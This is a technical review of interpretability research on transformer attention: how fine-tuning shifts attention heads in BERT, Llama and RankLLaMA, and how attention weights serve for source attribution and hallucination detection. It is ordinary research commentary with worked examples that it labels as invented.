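Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, fine-tuned the base version of BERT on seven tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks included judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers labelled about 400 heatmaps by hand, then trained an image classifier to sort many more into five types:

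- vertical stripes, where most words attend to the same token, nearly always BERT's classification or separator token
- diagonals, where words attend to their neighbours
- a mixture of stripes and diagonals
- blocks, where the words of each sentence in a pair attend to one another
- heterogeneous heatmaps, which have no fixed structure and vary with the text.

The researchers thought the heterogeneous type was the most likely to capture linguistic features. It made up 32% of heatmaps on a paraphrase task and 61% on a duplicate-question task. These figures are upper limits on the share of heatmaps that capture such features, since an irregular heatmap need not have any linguistic meaning.

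Kovaleva and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changed each head's attention. They listed the head's attention weights for a text before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists are proportional and lower otherwise. On every task except duplicate questions, attention changed most in the last two layers. Scores rose by an average of 35.9 points, and they concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind this gain.

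The evidence is too weak for this conclusion. Before fine-tuning, the model classified the sentiment of 49.1% of sentences correctly, no better than guessing, presumably because its output layer was untrained. Some of the improvement must come from training that layer. There may also be a simpler explanation for the change in the last layers' attention. A head computes its queries and keys from vectors that earlier layers have altered, so small changes in each layer can add up. Attention in layer 12 could therefore change a lot even if fine-tuning left that layer's own matrices unchanged.

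Cosine similarity can also miss changes that matter, because the largest weights dominate it. Suppose a word gives 0.9 of its attention to the separator, 0.08 to one word and 0.02 to another. If fine-tuning swaps the two smaller weights, the cosine similarity between the old and new weights is still 0.996.

Kovaleva and colleagues also found heads that attended more to nouns and direct objects after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, and to negation words after fine-tuning on one. These weights were negligible compared with those on the special tokens.

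They then disabled heads by giving every token in the text the same weight. Every task had at least one head whose removal improved performance. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on sentence similarity to 1.2 on paraphrases. On the paraphrase task and on RTE, a small inference dataset, disabling a random head helped on average. Disabling the whole first layer raised accuracy on RTE by 3.2 points, but disabling a layer lowered accuracy on two larger inference datasets by up to 0.2 points.

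Some of these gains may be due to chance, since disabling the best choice out of 144 heads will often appear to help on a small validation set. The average gain from disabling a random head does not depend on picking the best result, and it suggests that some of the attention patterns in the fine-tuned models did not help with the task or slightly interfered with it.

Fine-tuning changed the last two layers most, but some of the heads that mattered were in earlier layers. For both RTE and sentence similarity, the models relied on one head in layer 2 and another in layer 4. These heads attended strongly to words that appeared in both sentences, which is a sensible way to compare them.

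### Grammatical relations after fine-tuning

In *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) linked each word to the word that received its largest attention weight, excluding special tokens, and checked whether the two words were also linked grammatically. For each grammatical relation, they reported the accuracy of the best of BERT-large's 384 heads.

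The study compared the original model with one fine-tuned on CoLA, a dataset for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and one fine-tuned on MNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The baseline always predicts the most common distance between the two words. The figures are percentages.

| Relation | Baseline | BERT-large | After CoLA | After MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and its subject | 40.4 | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 |
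| Verb and its object | 40.5 | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Noun and its adjective | 78.7 | 84.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| Verb and an adverbial clause | 10.2 | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 |
| Verb and a clause that is its subject | 25.9 | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 |

Training on grammaticality made little difference. Training on inference improved the two relations that involve whole clauses and slightly weakened most of the others. Htut and colleagues suggest that a task about meaning leads heads to link distant words.

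Without a control task, it is unclear whether this improvement has anything to do with meaning. The control mattered in the negation experiment, where training BERT-large on arbitrary labels moved attention towards the negation cue as much as training on negation did. MNLI also has far more data than CoLA and two sentences per input, and either difference could have affected attention to distant words.

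The largest gain, from 48.1% to 63.0% for clauses that act as subjects, may also rest on very few sentences. All the reported accuracies for these clauses are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set had 27 examples. The gain would then be four more correct answers.

Individual heads may have changed even though the scores changed little after fine-tuning on CoLA. Htut and colleagues chose the best head separately for each model, so one head could have lost its ability to link verbs to their objects while another gained it, and the score would hardly have changed. Zhao and Bethard avoided this problem by tracking the same head throughout.

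Fine-tuning on grammatical analysis itself may have a clearer effect. *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019) describes a version of BERT trained to parse sentences. In one head, attention moved towards neighbouring word pieces, prepositions, articles and adjectives, and away from punctuation. This evidence comes from visually comparing attention on one example sentence, where 13 other heads behaved similarly.

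### Measuring how far attention has moved

Later studies usually replace cosine similarity with KL divergence, which treats each row of a heatmap as a distribution. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, define the change in one head, for one text, as

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\Vert\, q_i),$$

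where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, and $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the head's attention distributions from position *i* before and after fine-tuning. They average *D* over all the texts and then over the heads in a layer.

They applied this to GPT-2 Small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning all of each model's parameters. They used six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and English-to-French translation.

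The change varied a lot between models. In the figures Li and colleagues highlight, the layer averages for KL divergence were about 7 to 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0 to 1 for Llama-2-7B. A divergence of 7 is very large. To reach it, a head that had given all its attention to one token would have to give that token less than 0.1% after fine-tuning. KL divergence has no upper limit, so a few positions where a large weight fell almost to zero can dominate the average.

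Li and colleagues suggest that larger models need to change less because they already have more reusable features. However, they trained Llama-2-7B for fewer passes through the data than Llama-3.2-1B on five of the six datasets, which could also explain some of the difference.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a rank correlation between the weights of the most attended tokens as well as KL divergence, because KL divergence doesn't show whether the most attended tokens stayed the same. If a head's weights change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.35, 0.25), the KL divergence is above zero, but the rank correlation is 1 because the order is unchanged.

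That study compared models fine-tuned on clean data with models fine-tuned on data containing errors. When the researchers reversed 40% of the sentiment labels, Qwen2's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, yet its attention differed little from that of the model trained on clean labels. Wrong labels usually changed attention more than spelling or grammar mistakes did, so the small differences were not random. But a person comparing heatmaps of the two models would have seen little sign that one was barely better than guessing.

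### Edge attribution patching, step by step

Li and colleagues needed a separate measure of which parts of the fine-tuned model its performance depended on. Replacing each part in turn and running the model again would be slow, so they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of all these replacements from gradients. It works as follows:

1. Treat the model as a network whose nodes are the input embeddings, attention heads, feed-forward blocks and output. An edge runs from one component to a later one that reads what it wrote to the residual stream.
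2. Make a corrupted copy of each input that lacks the information the task requires. For sentiment, "a sometimes tedious film" loses the word "tedious". For question answering, the passage loses the answer, and for translation the model loses the whole English text.
3. Choose a measure of success. Li and colleagues used the difference between the model's score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one.
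4. Run the model on the original and the corrupted input, and record how much the information carried by each edge changes.
5. Calculate how sensitive the measure of success is to a small change in the input of the receiving component.
6. Multiply the change by the sensitivity, average over many texts and ignore the sign.

For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the result is

$$S_{u \to v} = \left|\, \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \Delta a_v\right] \right| ,$$

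where *L* is the measure of success, $a_v$ is the input of *v*, and $\Delta a_v$ is the difference that the original information from *u* makes to it, compared with the corrupted information.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, suppose the difference is (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.5). Their dot product is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so corrupting this edge should reduce the model's lead for the correct answer by about 0.5. This is an estimate because it assumes that the effect is proportional to the size of the change.

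Li and colleagues kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and tested them by replacing what they carried. This reduced performance by 79% to 86% across the models and tasks in the study, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random edges. The method is therefore better than chance at finding important edges.

The damage from random edges is surprising, however, because the models kept at least 90% of their performance when the researchers set all but the top 400 edges to zero. Perhaps corrupted information misleads a model more than missing information does. The ranking also depends somewhat on how the researchers corrupt the input. When they replaced sentiment words with a different filler word in GPT-2, the new scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 or 0.72 with the original ones.

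### Layers that changed and layers that mattered

Li and colleagues added up the importance scores of the top 400 edges in each layer and compared the totals with the average change in attention. The layers where attention changed most did not reliably have the highest importance.

Importance was also concentrated in fewer layers than the change in attention was. The entropy score used to measure this is 1 when a quantity is spread evenly across layers and 0 when it is all in one layer. Importance scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and the change in attention consistently scored higher.

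Li and colleagues describe the relationship between change and importance as weak, but they base this on charts and give no correlation coefficient. Their results do show that the layer with the largest change is not necessarily the most important, though they do not report how much better than chance one would do by picking that layer.

The change measure also covers only attention, while a layer's importance includes its feed-forward block. A layer could therefore rank high because of that block even if its attention heads did little, and feed-forward blocks were overrepresented among the important components.

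Li and colleagues also checked whether the important heads could be identified by a familiar attention pattern, that of induction heads. An induction head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue a repeated sequence. The overlap between the induction heads and the important heads was at most 16.7%. But this percentage is the number of shared heads divided by the total number of distinct heads in the two groups, so it must be low when one group is much larger than the other.

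The results for GPT-2 look different when converted back into numbers of heads. For CoQA, a question-answering dataset, 19 of the 24 induction heads were important, which is about the number expected by chance, since 109 of the model's 144 heads counted as important. For sentiment in film reviews, only two of the 24 were important, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Heads with the same attention pattern can therefore matter for one task and not for another.

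### A search reranker whose attention did track its gains

Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, reached a more positive result. They studied RankLLaMA-7B, a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. It reads a query followed by a document and scores the pair. Its developers fine-tuned it from Llama 2 with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to each.

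Because the corrections are separate, a researcher can remove them from chosen layers. Perlman and colleagues ran "keep" tests, which left corrections only in selected attention layers, and "omit" tests, which removed them only from selected attention layers. Unlike ordinary ablation, removing a correction returns the head to its state before fine-tuning, so the tests measure what fine-tuning added to the head rather than everything the head does.

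They tested 50 queries, each with one relevant document and 99 random ones, and scored the rankings with NDCG. With a single relevant document, NDCG is 1 if that document ranks first, 0.63 if second and 0.2 if 31st. The original model averaged 0.199 and the fully fine-tuned one 0.911.

Attention corrections mattered most in layers 10 to 18 of the 32. Keeping them only in groups of layers within this range raised NDCG by more than 0.4 over the original model, over half of the full gain. Omitting the corrections in layers 13 to 18 hurt performance most.

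However, the feed-forward blocks kept their corrections in every test, while the original model had none, so some of the gain of 0.4 may come from those blocks. This would also explain why keeping the corrections in almost any single attention layer helped by a similar amount. Comparisons between groups of layers still hold, because the feed-forward corrections were the same in every test.

Perlman and colleagues next measured how fine-tuning changed attention to three kinds of token pairs that matter in traditional search systems: identical words, any word attending to a rare word, and document words attending to query words. In each head, they divided the attention on these pairs by all the attention that did not fall on the first token, which was always the attention sink:

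$$N_f = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in P_f} a_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_{j>0} a_{ij}}$$

Here $P_f$ is the set of pairs of kind *f*, excluding those that point to the first token. Tokens are numbered from 0. If 0.9 of a document word's attention goes to the first token and 0.06 goes to the query, the query's share of the remainder is 0.06 / 0.1, or 60%.

After fine-tuning, attention to rare words rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell in later layers. Attention from document to query rose in layers 8 to 22. Attention between identical words generally fell from layer 11 onwards, except in the last layer.

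The researchers then took groups of consecutive layers and compared the change in attention in each group with the effect on NDCG of keeping or omitting the corrections in that group. The table gives the Spearman rank correlations. In the "omit" column, a negative correlation means that omitting the corrections reduced performance more in groups where attention to the feature had increased more.

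| Attention to | Keep, 3 layers | Keep, 4 layers | Keep, 6 layers | Omit, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical words | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| Rare words | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| Query words, from the document | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.71 | −0.68 |

The correlation for identical words was much stronger when one was in the document and the other in the query, at 0.92 for the "keep" tests with six layers. This makes sense for a search model, since a word matching itself or an earlier word in the same document is weak evidence of relevance.

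These correlations are less certain than they look because the groups of layers overlap. The model has 27 groups of six consecutive layers, but neighbouring groups share five layers, and only five groups fit without overlapping. Averaging over overlapping groups produces smooth curves, and two smooth curves that both peak in the middle of a network will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. The correlations also rose with group size, as expected if smoothing inflates them. Perlman and colleagues instead attribute the lower correlations for small groups to other layers compensating when only a few lose their corrections.

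The "rare" category is also broader than it sounds, because it includes every word less common than roughly the 180th most frequent, which is nearly every word except ones like "the" and "of". The result is better described as a shift of attention towards content words.

Perlman and colleagues repeated the study on a version of the model trained to rank whole documents instead of short passages. Keeping the attention corrections in layers 7 to 16 recovered over 70% of the gain, and attention from document to query again rose in the layers that mattered. The results for the other features differed between the two models, even though they share an architecture and a starting point.

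The study describes its account as correlational and doesn't prove that the changes in attention caused the better rankings. Removing a layer's corrections changes which tokens its heads attend to, but it can also change what information they pass on. A more direct test would block attention from the document to the query in layers 10 to 18 and leave the rest of the model unchanged. As few as 50 queries with random documents might be enough, but documents that are harder to rule out would show whether the model uses these layers for fine distinctions or only to reject documents on unrelated subjects.

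### Why the two studies disagree

Nobody appears to have applied both methods to the same model, so any explanation of the disagreement is an interpretation. The main difference is probably what the researchers meant by importance. Edge attribution patching identifies what the fine-tuned model uses, while removing a correction measures what fine-tuning added.

Suppose a head learned during pretraining to find words such as "tedious". A model fine-tuned on film reviews may depend on this head without changing it. Li and colleagues' method would give the head high importance and little change. Perlman and colleagues' method would give it low importance, because removing its correction would make no difference. Li and colleagues would therefore find a mismatch between importance and change even if every change in attention were useful.

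The studies also measured different changes in attention. KL divergence measures any movement of attention, even between two irrelevant words, while Perlman and colleagues counted only movement towards tokens they expected to be useful. They also found that total change can be misleading in a sense, because attention between identical words fell across most of the later layers but was a weaker predictor of performance than the other two features.

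The treatment of the attention sink makes a further difference. In this invented example, two heads start with the same attention weights and change in different ways:

| | Both heads before | Head A after | Head B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token (sink) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Content word | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Function word | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| KL divergence from before | – | 0.23 | 0.08 |
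| Content word's share without the sink | 80% | 80% | 20% |

Head A changed almost three times as much as head B, as measured by KL divergence. Head A did not change when the sink was excluded, but most of head B's remaining attention shifted from the content word to the function word.

Neither measure works in every case. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, head A now contributes about four times as much to the model as before, and Perlman and colleagues' measure would miss this increase. Li and colleagues' measure would detect the increase but could not distinguish a head that became more active from one that began to attend to different words.

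One could test part of this explanation by calculating the KL divergence for each group of layers in RankLLaMA and comparing it with the same changes in NDCG. A weak correlation would suggest that the kind of token that gains attention is what matters. A strong correlation would suggest that the disagreement comes from the tasks, the fine-tuning method or the definition of importance.

### Preferences, instructions, translation and reasoning

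Other studies also report that fine-tuning directs attention towards the part of the input that the task requires. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to follow preferences that a user had stated earlier. For example, if a user dislikes jazz, the model should not suggest jazz clubs for a trip to New Orleans. After training, the model followed preferences better on new topics, and its attention to the stated preference rose by up to 4.97%. They didn't test whether the increase in attention caused the improvement.

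Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, seems to have a similar effect. According to a summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026), *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that it adjusts attention heads to capture relationships relevant to instructions. Tuning also changes the feed-forward blocks, so changes in attention are only part of what the model learns.

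*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared the original LLaMA with two instruction-tuned versions, Alpaca and Vicuna. The study measured how much attaching an instruction to a sentence changed the attention within that sentence. Attention changed in all three models, most clearly in the early layers. In the deeper layers, the effect faded in LLaMA but grew in Alpaca and Vicuna. Instruction tuning therefore seems to have strengthened and extended an effect already present in the original model.

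Studies of which heads matter, rather than where they attend, often find that models rely on the same ones after fine-tuning. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose between a statement in the prompt and what they learned in training in *Rewired or Gated?*. In three model families, the original and instruction-tuned versions relied largely on the same components, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, but the strength of those components differed. This difference was enough to make the tuned models reject short false statements in the prompt far more often.

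Results for translation are similar. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, replaced the output of one component of Llama-2-7B at a time with that component's output from a prompt that did not ask for a translation. Fewer than 5% of heads had a substantial effect. Fine-tuning on example translations barely changed which heads mattered, but further pretraining on a billion tokens of text changed this considerably. Fine-tuning only 64 heads improved translation about as much as fine-tuning the whole model, so heads can get better at a role they already have.

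Training for mathematical reasoning seems to have a larger effect. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared models before and after such training using a variant of edge attribution patching. In a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, about two thirds of the originally important heads remained important, and many others became important. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, added fewer heads, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

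A head counts as "new" if it was among the important components after training but not before. A head just below the cut-off could therefore count as new after a small increase, so the finding may be closer to Pandere and colleagues' than it sounds. Park and colleagues also analysed each model on its own style of answer. The original model's answers began with phrases such as "To determine the", and the trained model's with phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may help produce the trained model's style and have little to do with mathematics.

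Switching off some of the new heads had mixed results. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on the AMC, an easier one.

| Model | Heads switched off | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 |
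| 7 billion parameters | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| 7 billion parameters | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |

Without the new heads, the smaller model did worse on all three tests, though it solved only one fewer problem on AIME 2024. The larger model solved four more problems on AIME 2024 without them, one more on AIME 2025, and slightly fewer on the AMC. Park and colleagues conclude that not all the heads that emerge in training are important for reasoning, and that some may interfere with it.

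## How well attention predicts which source text a model used

Someone reading a machine-written summary may only want to know which sentences of the article it depended on. Attention weights could be useful for this if they reliably identify those sentences, even if they do not explain the model's computation. Researchers test this by removing sentences from the article and measuring how much this lowers the probability that the model writes the same summary.

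### The deletion test

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) looks for the parts of a supplied text that caused a model to generate a particular statement, as distinct from the parts that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement but does not support it.

To test an attribution method, they delete the *k* sentences with the highest scores and measure the fall in the log-probability of the original statement:

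$$\text{drop}_k = \log P(Y \mid X) - \log P(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k \text{ sentences})$$

Here *Y* is the statement and *X* is the input. The researchers give the model the shortened input and the original statement, and record the probability it assigns to each word of the statement, rather than having it write a new summary.

Suppose that an article has three sentences:

- A: "A tribunal has closed the club's stadium for two matches."
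- B: "Fans threw flares at the visiting players in May."
- C: "The club has played in blue since 1931."

A model with only two attention heads writes, "The club must play two matches away from home." With the whole article, the statement has a probability of 0.40. The other numbers, also invented, are these:

| Sentence | Probability without it | Drop | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Average attention |
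|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 2.30 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Average attention ranks C first, so its top-1 drop is only 0.05. A method that ranked A first would score 2.30.

A second measure, the linear datamodeling score, tests the scores of all the sentences. Researchers delete random sets of sentences, add up the scores of those that remain, and calculate the rank correlation between these totals and the statement's actual probabilities after each deletion. A perfect method would score 1. In the example, if they delete one sentence at a time, the remaining average attention adds up to 0.65 without A, 0.80 without B and 0.55 without C. The statement's probabilities are 0.04, 0.20 and 0.38, so average attention scores −0.5.

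Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues applied both measures to news summaries and two kinds of question answering. In the CNN/DailyMail summaries, each statement usually depended on only a few sentences of the article, meaning that deleting them changed the statement's probability at least twofold. The attention score they tested was an average over all heads and layers. With Llama 3 8B, it performed nearly as well as their own method, ContextCite, which deletes at least 32 random sets of sentences for each statement and fits a linear model to the results. It did poorly with Microsoft's smaller Phi-3-mini, a difference that a developer could not have predicted.

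*On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) reports a similar test of a method called AttnAttrib on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles. Removing the text it selected greatly changed the probability of responses from the models Llama 3 8B and Vicuna. But a large change is hard to interpret without a comparison, since removing other text from the article might also have changed the probability.

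### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, suspected that averaging fails because it counts every head equally. Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient for each head. The score of passage *i* is

$$s_i = \sum_h \theta_h \, \bar{a}_{h,i},$$

where $\bar{a}_{h,i}$ is the attention that head *h* gives to the passage, averaged over the tokens of the statement, and $\theta_h$ is the head's coefficient. They train the coefficients as follows:

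1. The model responds to 2,000 training prompts.
2. For each response, they hide a random half or so of the source tokens from all the attention heads, and record the new probability of the generated text. They do this 32 times.
3. They adjust the coefficients until the total score of the visible tokens correlates as closely as possible with these probabilities.
4. They fix the coefficients and use them on new texts without hiding anything.

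In the football example, training might give head 1 a coefficient of 1 and head 2 a coefficient of 0.1. The scores would then be 0.61 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.18 for C, which is the correct order. The attention weights are the same as before, but head 2 now has little effect on the scores.

In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, using CNN/DailyMail summaries and three question-answering datasets, AT2 consistently beat both average attention and gradients. It performed about as well as ContextCite's approach with many deletions per statement, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, so a developer might not need news articles to train AT2 for news summaries.

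These main results average over all four datasets, but examples from CNN/DailyMail suggest how the methods differ on summaries. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini summarised a column about Hillary Clinton's approach to running for president as a woman. Average attention highlighted three sentences, including a joke about a sequel to *50 Shades of Grey*. AT2 highlighted five, including one that said Clinton had decided to "fully embrace her womanhood". Three of AT2's five sentences were also among the five that stood out after 256 random deletions, compared with one of average attention's three.

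Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but scoring a new statement then takes less than half the time of a single run. ContextCite needs at least 32 runs for every statement. AT2 therefore takes less total computation after about 2,000 statements.

AT2's success is good evidence that attention weights contain information about which text a model used. It supports attention heatmaps less strongly, because the information becomes reliable only after AT2 has been trained to weight each head. The useful heads also differ between models. In Phi-3.5-mini the largest coefficients were in the middle layers, while in Llama 3.1 8B they were spread more evenly.

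Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits of AT2. First, it adds up the effects of separate passages, so it cannot represent how they interact, for example when two sentences report the same fact. Second, attention reflects all the words the model might write next, not only the one it writes. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, so a highlighted sentence may be evidence for the word the model didn't write.

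### Attention to the source and unsupported statements

A summary can also contain statements that nothing in the article supports. *Lookback Lens*, the classifier introduced earlier, detects these from the following ratio, calculated for each head and each generated token:

$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{source}} + \bar{a}_{\text{new}}},$$

where the two terms are the average attention per source token and per generated token. The classifier averages this ratio over a stretch of text for each of the model's 1,024 heads, then combines the results with learned coefficients to estimate whether the stretch is supported.

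Because the ratio uses average attention per token, it depends on the lengths of the article and the summary. Suppose a head always gives 0.8 of its attention to an 800-token article and 0.2 to the summary. When the summary has 20 tokens, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.09. When it has 100 tokens, the second average falls to 0.002 and the ratio rises to 0.33, although the head divides its attention in the same way. The classifier may therefore learn partly from where in the summary a statement appears. If the source includes the first token of the input, an inactive head that uses this token as an attention sink will also seem to attend to the article.

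To train the classifier, the researchers had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported parts of the summaries. Human annotators checked 70 examples and agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time. Only about half of the summaries had no unsupported statements.

The table gives results on summaries as AUROC, the percentage of cases in which a detector rates a random supported passage above a random unsupported one. Guessing would give 50. The detector rates passages that GPT-4o has already marked in the easier test, and every window of eight tokens in the harder one, as it would have to in practice.

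| Detector | Marked passages, trained on summaries | Marked passages, trained on question answering | Windows, trained on summaries | Windows, trained on question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 88.8 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 66.1 |
| Internal vectors, layer 28 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 95.2 | 57.7 |

A published model that checks whether one text follows from another scored 76.6 on marked passages and 57.1 on windows, without training on either dataset.

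Lookback ratios transferred better to summaries than the internal vectors did, but they did worse on windows from familiar data. The internal-vector detector's score of 95.2 on those windows is suspicious, since it scored only 83.3 on the easier test. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so if some neighbours were split between the training and test sets, the detector could have recognised test windows from their overlap with training windows.

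For some heads, text was more likely to be accurate when the head attended more to what the model had already written, so more attention to the source does not always indicate a better-supported statement. The researchers suggest that these heads keep the summary consistent with itself. The signal is also spread across many heads. A detector trained on question answering scored 71.2 on summaries with the ten most influential heads, 82.8 with the top 100 and 85.3 with all of them, so no single heatmap would show a reader what it uses.

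The detector can also improve summaries as the model writes them. The model generates eight candidate continuations of eight tokens each, and the detector selects the one it scores as best supported. On the BBC articles in XSum, this raised the share of accurate summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, although the detector was trained only on CNN/DailyMail.

Transfer to another model is harder because a head in one model has no obvious counterpart in another. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 1,600 heads of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 to the 1,024 heads of the smaller one so they could reuse the existing classifier. After training on question answering, the transferred detector scored 73.5 on marked passages in summaries, compared with 84.0 for one trained on the larger model. On windows it scored 58.8, but the one trained on the larger model scored only 60.4.

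These two models belong to the same family, so this is an easy test. The separate evaluation described earlier found the classifier much less reliable. *LEMON* (2026) addresses the harder problem of using attention maps to monitor models that the detector was not trained on.

### Where attention ranks in recent benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks give attention fairly low ranks, but neither tests a learned combination of heads.

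*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) identifies a flaw in tests that use each word's score as the probability of keeping or hiding it. In one such test of sufficiency, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of remaining, so a method that gives every word a high score keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17, so random scores beat attention by 0.132 to 0.052.

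Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power. They choose the power for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, the scores 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.28. Their square roots are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.47. The words keep the same ranking, but more of them remain on average.

One study compared nine sets of scores on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, including random scores and its own new method. It tested raw attention from the last layer only. On one model, raw attention ranked sixth for sufficiency and seventh for comprehensiveness, below random scores on the second measure. On the other model, it ranked fourth for both.

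Attention's seventh place depends on one dataset, BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Its comprehensiveness scores are much larger than those of the other four datasets, so it dominates the average. Without it, attention would rank second. None of the datasets contains news summaries, so the results are weak evidence about attention in summarisation. Huang and Chan also found that most methods beat random scores only when more than half of the words counted as important, so the test may not separate good methods from bad ones very well.

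Grad-ELLM multiplies a token weight derived from attention by the value vector and by the gradient of the next word's score. In its developers' tests, it ranked first for comprehensiveness on both models but seventh for sufficiency. The comprehensiveness result fits the mathematical argument that an attention weight must be combined with information about the value vector to measure a contribution.

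*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) addresses indirect influence. A source sentence can affect a later statement through text the model has already generated, but most methods count only the direct influence.

Suppose a model reads sentences 1 and 2, then writes sentences 3 and 4. Sentence 3 gets 0.9 of its influence from sentence 1 and 0.1 from sentence 2. Sentence 4 gets 0.2 from sentence 1, 0.3 from sentence 2 and 0.5 from sentence 3. Sentence 2 therefore has more direct influence on sentence 4 than sentence 1 does. Including the path through sentence 3 reverses the order, giving sentence 1 a total of 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.65 and sentence 2 a total of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. The calculation resembles attention rollout, but follows paths through the generated text instead of through layers.

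Walker and Ewetz used this graph with five scoring methods. One multiplies attention, summed over all heads and layers, by integrated gradients. To test each method, they replaced the prompt's sentences one after another with end-of-text tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on questions that require several steps of reasoning. A lower number means the method found the important sentences sooner.

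| Scoring method | Direct influence only | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each sentence, measure the output's probability | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Replace words with plausible alternatives | 0.358 | 0.319 |
| Replace each sentence, measure the whole distribution | 0.332 | 0.320 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 |

The graph improved every method, but the attention-based score came last or tied for last in 15 of the 16 deletion tests that Walker and Ewetz highlight for the graph. This is weak evidence against attention itself, because integrated gradients did almost as badly on their own.

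The comparison also favours the methods that replace sentences, because the test makes the same kind of change. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) warns that the drop and the linear datamodeling score likewise favour methods that leave out one source at a time. AT2 has a similar advantage over plain averaging because it is trained on the effects of hiding text, which the test also measures.

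### Does deletion produce an unnatural input?

Ordinary language models are rarely trained on text with random words missing, so if a model's output changes after a deletion, the cause may be the unfamiliar form of the text rather than the loss of the deleted words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue that a deletion test is valid only if the model has been trained to handle missing text.

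Steerling-8B is trained to restore masked tokens, so its training inputs already use masks to mark absent tokens. Its reported benchmark results are within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But this approach requires a different kind of training, so it cannot validate deletion tests on existing models such as Llama 3.

Other researchers try to make the change less abrupt. One method Walker and Ewetz tested replaces words with plausible alternatives from another model. Huang and Chan set the embeddings of some words to zero, though they acknowledge that the result may still differ from natural text.

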